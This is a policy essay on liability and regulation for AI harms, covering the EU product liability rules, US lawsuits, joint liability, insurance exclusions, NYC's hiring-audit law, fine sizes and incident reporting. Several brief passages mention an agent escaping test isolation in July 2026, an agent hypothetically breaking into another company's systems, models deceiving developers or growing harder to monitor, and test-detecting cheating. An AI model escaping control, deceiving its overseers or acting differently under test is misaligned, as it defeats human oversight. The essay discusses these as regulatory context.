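The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) combines strict liability with joint and several liability. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected from 9 December. The 1985 rules that the directive replaces still govern older products, so a tool the county has used unchanged since 2025 would come under them.

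The directive defines software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book is not strictly liable for bad advice in it. Courts may find this line hard to draw when a chatbot gives bad advice, because the advice is information but the software that produced it is a product.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, or sells one under their own name, so the integrator is the manufacturer of the fraud tool. The laboratory is the manufacturer of a component, and is also liable if a defect in its model made the tool defective. It can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the integrator's design or instructions. If the laboratory is outside the EU, an injured person can also claim from its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

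Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity. If an integrator builds an exempt model into a product it sells, the integrator alone is liable for the model's defects.

The county is not liable under the directive if it only uses the tool. It can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the tool outside the integrator's control, much as it can take on a provider's duties under the AI Act. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. Whoever made the modification can escape liability by proving that the harm came from a part they did not change.

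A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence when the defect comes from a software update under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. A laboratory or integrator therefore can't avoid liability for a bad update by proving that the version it originally sold was sound.

The directive's recitals add that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. This is a fairly direct answer to Matthias, who thought it unjust to hold anyone responsible for a machine that keeps learning. But the manufacturer still has a "development risk" defence if the most advanced scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. The defence might cover a flaw in a model that no known test could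 find, unless the country has dropped the defence, as Finland's draft law would.

The biggest limitation for the claimant is that the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and the loss of personal data files. Financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not count on their own. Her $10,000 loss is purely financial, so she can't recover it under the directive. If the eviction caused depression that a doctor certified, she could claim for treatment and lost earnings, but she would have to link the illness to a defect in the tool.

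ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for injuries but not for lost money. Refused loans and rejected job applications mostly cause financial loss, as do many mistakes by AI agents. The same source reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses its agent causes.

### Proving that software was defective

The directive is much more useful to someone with a physical injury. Suppose a hospital's sepsis tool fails to flag a case after an update, and the patient loses a foot. The patient must prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but most of the evidence is on the company's computers.

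If the patient's claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document. It can also require the company to present technical records in a form the patient's lawyer can understand.

The court must also presume some facts in the patient's favour:

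| What has happened or what the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose the evidence it must | The tool was defective |
| The tool broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this harm | The tool was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm | The tool was defective |
| The tool was defective, and such defects typically cause this harm | The defect caused the harm |
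| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. According to the recitals, the rule about mandatory safety requirements covers products that lack legally required logging, so a company that leaves out logs to save money may lose a lawsuit as a result. The subpostmasters in the Horizon cases faced the opposite presumption, that the computer had worked properly.

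The presumption for cases where proof is excessively difficult probably matters most for AI. National courts often require a high degree of probability, which a patient can rarely show without explaining how a model works. Under the directive, the patient has to show only that a defect is likely, and can show that proof is too difficult without explaining the system's inner workings.

Even if the hospital was careless too, perhaps by ignoring other signs of sepsis, the tool's manufacturer has to pay the patient in full. It can then try to recover part of the money from the hospital. The directive guarantees a right of recovery only against other companies liable under it, so that claim depends on national law.

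### National laws and the withdrawn directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished theirs. Another twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken early steps and five had made no known public progress.

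Germany's parliament voted on its product liability bill on 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed it, according to a press statement from the governing coalition (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Someone injured in a country without a new law may have to sue under the old one, which may not clearly treat software as a product.

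The national laws will also differ. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) notes that Denmark's draft makes distributors liable unless they prove they were not at fault. Finland and Sweden use softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which may make the presumption tied to that phrase easier to obtain. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

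A second directive, the AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, could have helped the benefits claimant. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a party's fault had caused the system's output. It could have applied to deployers such as the county, and to financial losses where national law allows compensation for them.

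The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability rules in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, attributes the withdrawal to the Commission's drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Commission also said it saw no prospect of agreement. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October 2026, Socialist and Green members called for new liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

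The AI Act sets duties and fines but gives a claimant no right to compensation. She can still sue for carelessness under national law, and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive would only have made carelessness easier to prove. Its withdrawal therefore matters most to people who have a good claim but can't get the evidence.

### Four American cases

American courts have had to adapt older law. Hilbert discusses four prominent cases, each of which applied a different legal theory to a company. Two of them, *K.G.M. v. Meta* and *Anderson v. TikTok*, concern recommendation systems, which choose the posts and videos people see, so these two provide only indirect guidance on chatbots and hiring tools.

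Cases about recommendation systems depend on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. In *K.G.M.*, a young woman blamed Instagram and YouTube for harming her mental health. The judge held that Section 230 protects decisions about what to publish, but not design choices such as beauty filters, weak age checks and features that keep people watching. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million as punishment. It held Instagram's owner, Meta, 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Both companies disputed the verdict, which does not bind other courts.

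In *Anderson*, a ten-year-old girl died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge". A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect them. It sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether TikTok must pay. Other appeals courts have read Section 230 differently. Hilbert reported in October 2026 that the Supreme Court had not settled the disagreement.

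In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son formed an intense attachment to a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed claims about defects in the app's design to proceed as product liability claims, and declined to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Google remained a defendant because it had allegedly supplied underlying technology while knowing the risks. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective.

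In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley says that Workday's applicant-screening software rejected him from more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, since they had handed it some of the work of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. These rulings only allowed the case to continue, although Hilbert describes the company as having been held liable.

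| Case | Technology | Party the route reaches | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *K.G.M.* | Recommendations | The company that designs the platform | Harm that comes only from other people's posts |
| *Anderson* | Recommendations | The company that chooses what to show | Videos that users search for themselves |
| *Garcia* | Chatbot | The chatbot company, and perhaps its technology supplier | Harm that comes from the words rather than the design |
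| *Mobley* | Hiring tool | The software vendor, alongside the employer | The developer of an underlying model |

None of these routes fits the benefits claimant well. *Mobley* comes closest, because the county also delegated part of its decision to a supplier. But Lin relied on employment discrimination laws that cover an employer's agents, and the claimant would need a similar law on public benefits. American product liability law, like the EU directive, generally does not cover purely financial losses. She may have to sue the county for negligence, but many states limit such claims against public bodies.

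### Whether joint liability makes companies careless

Defenders of joint and several liability say that it protects victims without making anyone less careful. This is largely right when every party can pay, because defendants can recover from one another until each has paid its own share. But the shares have to be based on fault. If a court split every loss in half, the developer in the earlier care example would have too little reason to test.

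Dividing responsibility is harder when a company can't pay its share. Suppose the fraud tool causes $1 million of losses across the county, and the integrator's share is $400,000 but it owns only $100,000. A $150,000 test would have prevented the losses. Under either liability rule, though, the integrator saves money by skipping the test, since it can't lose more than it has. The claimants bear the missing $300,000 under several liability, while the county bears it under joint liability. Because the county chose the supplier and could have asked for proof of insurance, joint liability may increase care, provided the deployer has a real choice of suppliers.

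A common objection is that the richest defendant ends up paying for other people's faults. Suppose a court holds the laboratory 5% responsible for the claimant's $10,000 loss, the integrator 35% and the county 60%. The integrator is bankrupt, and the claimant sues the laboratory for the full amount. The laboratory pays $10,000, recovers $6,000 from the county and bears the remaining $4,000, eight times its own $500 share.

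That seems unfair, but making the claimant bear the integrator's $3,500 would be worse, since she did nothing wrong. A better solution is to divide the missing amount among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault, as an American model law proposed in 1977. The laboratory would then pay about $770 and the county about $9,230. Some states limit joint liability instead. In Texas, it generally applies only to a defendant more than 50% responsible. California keeps it for financial losses, but for pain and suffering each defendant pays only its own share.

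A common fund could also cover what bankrupt companies owe. The EU directive allows countries to set one up, preferably without public money. Hilbert mentions two American models, a tax on every dose of vaccine and compulsory pooled insurance for nuclear operators. About 60% of the vaccine fund's awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay people quickly, but a flat levy would cost a careful company as much as a careless one.

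Contracts are a more serious threat to care, because they can stop one defendant from recovering money from another. The EU directive bars companies from using a contract to limit what they owe an injured person, but it lets a manufacturer that builds in a small software company's component agree not to recover money from that company. The German and Slovak drafts left out the rule allowing such agreements, and the German government explained that existing contract law made it unnecessary.

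This protects small software makers but not small deployers. Suppose the county's contract limits the integrator's liability to one year's fees, or $30,000. Fifty claimants each lose $10,000 and sue the county because they have never heard of the integrator. The county pays them $500,000. The integrator's 40% share would be $200,000, but the county can recover only $30,000 and bears the other $470,000 itself. The integrator pays just 15% of its share, so it has much less reason to test handwritten forms.

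Here, joint liability protects the claimants, but the contract's limit on liability gives the integrator less reason to be careful. Legislators could make such limits unenforceable against small deployers when the supplier was at fault. Suppliers would probably raise their prices, but the county could see that cost before it bought the tool.

### When insurers leave AI out

Insurance can solve much of the problem of bankrupt defendants, and an insurer that charges careless companies more also gives them a reason to improve. But some insurers have been trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude liabilities related to AI. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use the exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American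 insurers, produced optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026.

Insurers have good reason to worry when many customers use the same model. An insurer can cover 50 counties against fire because they are unlikely to all have major fires in the same week. If all 50 use the same fraud-detection tool, one bad update can produce claims from every county at once.

In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering insurance, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses when AI tools perform badly. The insurer assesses a model first and pays if it later does much worse than expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. This would help if a tool got worse after an update. It would be less useful to a county whose tool performs exactly as it did in the integrator's tests but flags mostly honest people because so few of the county's claims are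 false.

*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a notice to German insurance brokers, warns that the EU's new rules could expose businesses to liabilities that their existing insurance does not cover. Reed Smith advises companies to check how their policies treat software, lost data and psychological injury.

If the integrator's insurance policy excludes AI, the integrator can keep its promise to repay the county only out of its own assets. The county should read the policy, including the exclusions, before signing the contract.

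## How regulators can penalise substance rather than paperwork

A lawsuit depends on an injured person who knows what happened and can afford a lawyer. A regulator can act without such a person, and before anyone loses her rent money. But regulators learn about most organisations mainly from the documents those organisations file, and the county could file excellent documents while its caseworkers spend 25 seconds on each flag.

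### Rules on methods, processes and results

A law can try to prevent wrong suspensions by prescribing the county's methods, setting a result it must achieve, or imposing a process duty, which is a duty to plan, assess or document. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer compared these approaches in 2003. Process duties apply while an organisation plans, rules on methods while it acts, and rules on results once the effects appear.

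| Kind of rule | What it might require of the county | How the county could comply and still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Phone every claimant before suspending a payment | Phone once, at a time when most people are at work |
| Process | Assess the risk of wrong flags and plan for it | Write a thorough plan and ignore it |
| Result | Wrongly suspend no more than one honest household in 1,000 | Stop looking for wrong suspensions, so that few come to light |

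Coglianese and Lazer thought that a rule on methods works best when the regulator knows a method that suits nearly everyone, and that a rule on results works best when the regulator can measure the results cheaply. Process duties are most useful when organisations differ a lot and results are hard to measure. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, which helps explain why lawmakers rely so heavily on process duties. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It prescribes no particular standard for these disclosures, according to an analysis for the State Assembly.

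A regulator that penalises substance can still require documentation, but it fines an organisation for harm, dangerous conduct or a false record, and doesn't accept a complete file as a defence.

### When the file replaces the work

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system of controls instead of its work, because the system is easier to inspect. This gives organisations a reason to build controls that will pass an inspection. An auditor could confirm that the county has an oversight policy, a training certificate for every caseworker and a log entry for every review, all without opening a claim file.

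Besides wasting time, paperwork can protect a company from the people the law was meant to help, as the sociologist Lauren Edelman found in American employment law. Civil rights statutes banned discrimination but were vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded with visible structures such as equal-opportunity policies, compliance officers and complaint procedures. Some of these helped, but others changed little, and Edelman called that kind of response symbolic compliance. Judges gradually came to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked.

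The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment could also become a paperwork exercise. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a draft template that deployers will have to complete and send to the regulator. The template will become an automated online tool. A standard form should help small offices and make assessments easier to compare, but it will also make them easier to complete without thinking, perhaps by asking a chatbot to fill in the boxes. If a county writes that its caseworkers phone claimants before suspending payments, the regulator should ask for records of the calls to 30 claimants whose payments were suspended.

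### New York City's hiring law

New York City has had such a law for AI since July 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get an independent "bias audit" every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool. It was the first law to require such audits of commercial hiring systems.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women for interview, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate for discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool selected women half as often as men would comply by publishing that figure. Employers who published nothing would break the law even if their tool were fair.

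Employers also largely decide whether the law applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can rent the same software and only one may need an audit, depending on how each describes its procedure.

*Null Compliance* (2024) measured how employers responded to the law. In autumn 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

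The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. An outsider can't tell these employers from the ones that ignored their duty, a problem the study calls "null compliance". Researchers can therefore count the employers that visibly comply but can't work out what share of the rest should have.

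The published audits were also suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. That may have been rational. The largest fine, $1,500 a day, comes to $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and a published ratio of 0.6 could help someone win a discrimination case that would cost the employer much more. A law that requires disclosure but doesn't penalise the discrimination itself can therefore put an employer that publishes a bad result at more risk than one that withholds it.

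### An audit of the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement and called the enforcement ineffective.

The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of these calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an operator told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

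The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the public posting. The department did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

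The commissioner at the time had given part of the explanation six months earlier. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the city council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap. It had also received few complaints.

The department responded to the audit by saying there was no evidence of widespread violations. This is not very reassuring, because it relied mainly on complaints to find violations and most of the test complaints had not reached it. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, and promised to interview employers and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. But it refused to study why it got so few complaints or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. *Null Compliance* had read the law as giving the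 department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had this power and rarely used it.

The department has changed a lot since then. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer regulator. Levine told the council that the department had a budget of about $78.5 million and an authorised staff of 561, the highest in its history, though only 409 people were in post in May (*Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, 2026). A new data division helped recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for food delivery workers, according to Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division*.

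It is less clear what has changed for job applicants. None of the enforcement actions that Levine listed in May came under the hiring law. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in the autumn he set out a city strategy for AI that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, counted algorithmic decisions among Levine's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

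The DoorDash case suggests how enforcement could improve. An analyst can calculate underpayment from records of work and pay. Fairness in hiring is harder to judge, but an analyst with the tool's scores and the applicants' groups could recalculate the impact ratios, which would reveal much more than checking whether the employer had posted a PDF.

### Disasters too rare to measure

New York's experience is a good argument for penalising substance, at least when harm is common enough to count. A regulator could check a random sample of 200 suspended claims to see how many of the claimants were honest, and fine or restrict the county accordingly. The county could then decide how to suspend fewer honest people, whether by phoning claimants, retraining its caseworkers or giving up the tool. It probably knows better than the regulator which would cost least.

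Penalising only bad results doesn't work for disasters that almost never happen. Suppose a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the careless laboratory has a 90% chance of a clean record and the careful one has a 99% chance. A regulator that looked only at results would probably see no difference between them. If the catastrophe did happen, the fine would come too late, and the damage could exceed everything the laboratory owned. This is the main reason to keep process duties for frontier models.

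A disaster might not happen for a century, but the shortcuts that make one more likely are often common, and a regulator can look for those. Suppose a laboratory tells the regulator that a second engineer approves every change to its safety filters, but staff skip this step for one change in ten. An inspector who examines 30 changes chosen at random will miss the problem only if all 30 had approval. The chance of that is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a few days of work would very probably expose the false claim.

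The regulator can also rerun the laboratory's evaluations. If the laboratory reports that its model gave forbidden help in 1% of trials, an inspector who repeats the test 200 times should see about two failures. Twelve would be very unlikely to occur by chance, provided the trials were independent. The laboratory might still have reported honestly, since the inspector could have tested a newer version or used different settings, but it would have to explain the discrepancy. Inspectors should also vary the test conditions. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on diesel emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, where the cars' software did not detect a test.

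Interviews can reveal things that neither method can. An inspector could ask several engineers separately how long the safety tests took, whether anyone objected to the release and what happened next, and then compare their answers with the company's report. Staff may be afraid to answer honestly, so they need protection from retaliation and a way to contact the regulator without their managers' knowledge.

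Some experimental evidence suggests that checking records makes them more truthful. *Null Compliance* cites work by Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013), who ran a two-year trial with factories in Gujarat, India. Factories had been choosing and paying the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported false readings just below the legal limit. In the trial, some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The trial changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the repeat readings achieved alone.

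A true record can also describe bad safety work. A laboratory might accurately report that it tested a dangerous model for two days and ignored the results. The law therefore also needs some minimum standards of conduct. Just as police can arrest a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone, regulators could penalise a laboratory for running a hazardous test without enough isolation, whether or not an agent escaped, as one did in July 2026.

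### How large a fine must be

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a potential offender compares the gain from an offence with the punishment multiplied by the chance of receiving it. Let *s* be what a company saves by breaking a rule, *p* the chance that a regulator detects and penalises the violation, and *F* the fine. The expected fine is *p* × *F*, so a company that cares only about money will comply if

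*F* > *s* ÷ *p*.

If the chance of detection is 10%, a fine deters a violation only if it is more than ten times the money saved by the violation. A law that caps fines at $1 million then deters only violations that save less than $100,000.

Suppose a developer would earn an extra $10 million a week from a new model, and can release it two weeks early by skipping some of the safety tests it promised. It saves $20 million, so at a 10% chance of detection the fine would have to exceed $200 million. The maximum fines under the frontier laws compare as follows for a developer with a worldwide turnover of $20 billion:

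| Law | Maximum fine | Largest saving it deters at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $300,000 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million |

Only the EU's maximum fine would make the developer wait. A cap set as a percentage of turnover also rises as a company grows, while a fixed cap matters less each year to companies growing as fast as AI developers have.

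Fines are more effective than this rule suggests because it leaves out several factors. A developer caught lying about safety could lose lawsuits as well as customers and staff. California might also count each false statement as a separate violation, so 50 of them could cost $50 million. But these fines are maximums, and regulators usually impose less.

The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. SB 53 grew out of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended that the state "trust but verify". *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. If that brings the chance of detection down to 2%, the $1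 million cap deters only violations that save less than $20,000, which is very little for a company of this size. California's new audit laws don't solve this, because the audits are voluntary.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it penalises large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks. Both rules concern substance, because a regulator has to find out what really happened. But because developers write the frameworks themselves, the law gives them a reason to be vague. A promise of 500 hours of expert testing is much easier to break than a promise of "appropriate" testing. A regulator should therefore be able to reject a framework that is too vague to check.

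Fines work poorly against public bodies. The AI Act lets each EU country decide how far its regulators may fine public authorities, so in some countries the county might face no fine. If it were fined, the money could come out of the budget for rent support. A regulator would do better to order the benefits office to stop using the tool, repay the households it wrongly cut off and prove that its new procedure works before using the tool again.

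### The AI Office's first questions

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, restrict access to it, and fine a developer merely for refusing to provide information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Its AI Office began by asking developers for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August, although other accounts put them as late as 1 September. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, had found the office very cooperative before August. It now expected developers to have worked out which rules applied to them, drafted their documentation and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. It also asked developers of models with systemic risk about their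 additional duties.

By November the Commission was asking about events as well as documents. Uuk relays a report that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. It wanted to know how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that the newest models are getting harder to monitor. These questions suit a regulator interested in substance because it can compare the answers with server logs and attack victims' records.

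Apparently, no fine or order had followed by 24 November. Around that time, several campaign groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent EU leaders an open letter asking the Commission to follow its questions, where necessary, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and how its models scored.

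Three months is a short time to build a case that will survive in court, so the slow start doesn't necessarily mean the office is weak. A better test is whether it checks any of the answers it receives. If a developer learns that nobody reran its evaluations, it will treat the next request as more paperwork.

### Reporting incidents

Regulators often learn about an incident only if the developer reports it. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every three months, of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. New York's law allows 72 hours for an incident report. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice commit to filing a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days of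 a serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

These deadlines matter less than what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a model's escape from its developer's control counts only if the model causes death or bodily injury, causes what the law defines as a catastrophe, or deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer therefore might not have to report an agent that breaks into another company's computers but physically hurts nobody, depending on how one judges any deception involved. Requiring reports of near misses would make more sense, since near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses.

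Developers also need a reason to report incidents. If concealing an incident carries a 10% chance of a $1 million fine, the expected cost of hiding it is $100,000. A developer that expects a report to cost $5 million in lost sales will be tempted to stay silent. Regulators can narrow this gap by punishing concealment much more heavily, and by reducing the penalty for the mistake behind an incident when the developer reports it promptly.

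SB 53 makes reporting less risky for developers by keeping the reports confidential. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* notes that they are exempt from public-records requests and that the state will publish an annual summary without names. This should encourage candour, but it makes outsiders less able to notice false reports. The state could keep most reports secret and still share the technical details with other developers, whose models may have the same flaw.

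### Waymo on the freeway

California acted on conduct much more directly on 11 November 2026, when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several of the cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, Fortune reported that month.

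The state acted without waiting for a crash or having to show that Waymo's documents were defective. It limited the ban to the setting where the problems had occurred, so the cars kept giving rides on city streets. For a company whose business depends on permission to operate, losing part of that permission is probably a stronger penalty than a $1 million fine, and it starts to protect people the same day.

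A short ban while Waymo fixes how its cars handle unusual road closures seems reasonable, as long as the state sets out what the company must demonstrate to return. The main argument against the ban is that it may put passengers into more dangerous cars. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that advantage held on freeways, every ride that moved to a human driver would raise the risk slightly. But an average over so many miles is weak evidence of how the cars respond to an unusual closure, where a mistake at freeway speed could kill construction workers.

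Much of this was possible because the cars were on public roads, where police could see them. Outsiders can't watch an AI laboratory's internal tests in the same way, or see a caseworker click "suspend" on a claim. In those settings, a regulator needs the records and inspections first.

### Skills, money and capture

Suppose 1,000 organisations in a country use high-risk AI tools and each inspection takes one inspector ten working days. Five inspectors working 200 days a year could visit 100 organisations, giving each a 10% chance of an inspection. The chance of detection is lower, because inspectors don't recognise every violation they see. New York's department found one problem where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17. If inspectors caught only one violation in 17, the chance of detection would fall to about 0.6%, and to deter violations a fine would have to be 170 times what an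 organisation saves by breaking the rules, instead of ten times. Training inspectors could achieve as much as a very large increase in fines, and would be fairer than ruining the few organisations that happened to get caught.

AI companies can usually pay specialists more than governments can. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing of models. Smaller regulators could share a team of specialists or hire private auditors, but they need to know enough to recognise a bad audit. They also need funding that doesn't depend on the goodwill of the companies they supervise. A compulsory levy on developers would be safer than voluntary contributions, provided the developers had no say in how the regulator spent it.

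A regulator can also become too close to the industry, a problem known as capture. This can happen without bribery, because officials may come to see problems as the companies do when they talk to them every day, depend on them for information and may want to work for them later. It is hard to avoid in frontier AI because the field is small. Since contributing to the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show improper influence, and the state has gained someone who knows the law well. But they support requiring a waiting period before an official who has supervised a developer can work for it, and requiring regulators to publish their reasons for closing a case.

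The failures the Comptroller found in New York look more like inexperience and neglect than regulatory capture, and the department might not have discovered them itself. Outsiders should therefore test regulators regularly. The Comptroller learned the most by phoning in a complaint and seeing where it went, which was also one of its cheapest methods.
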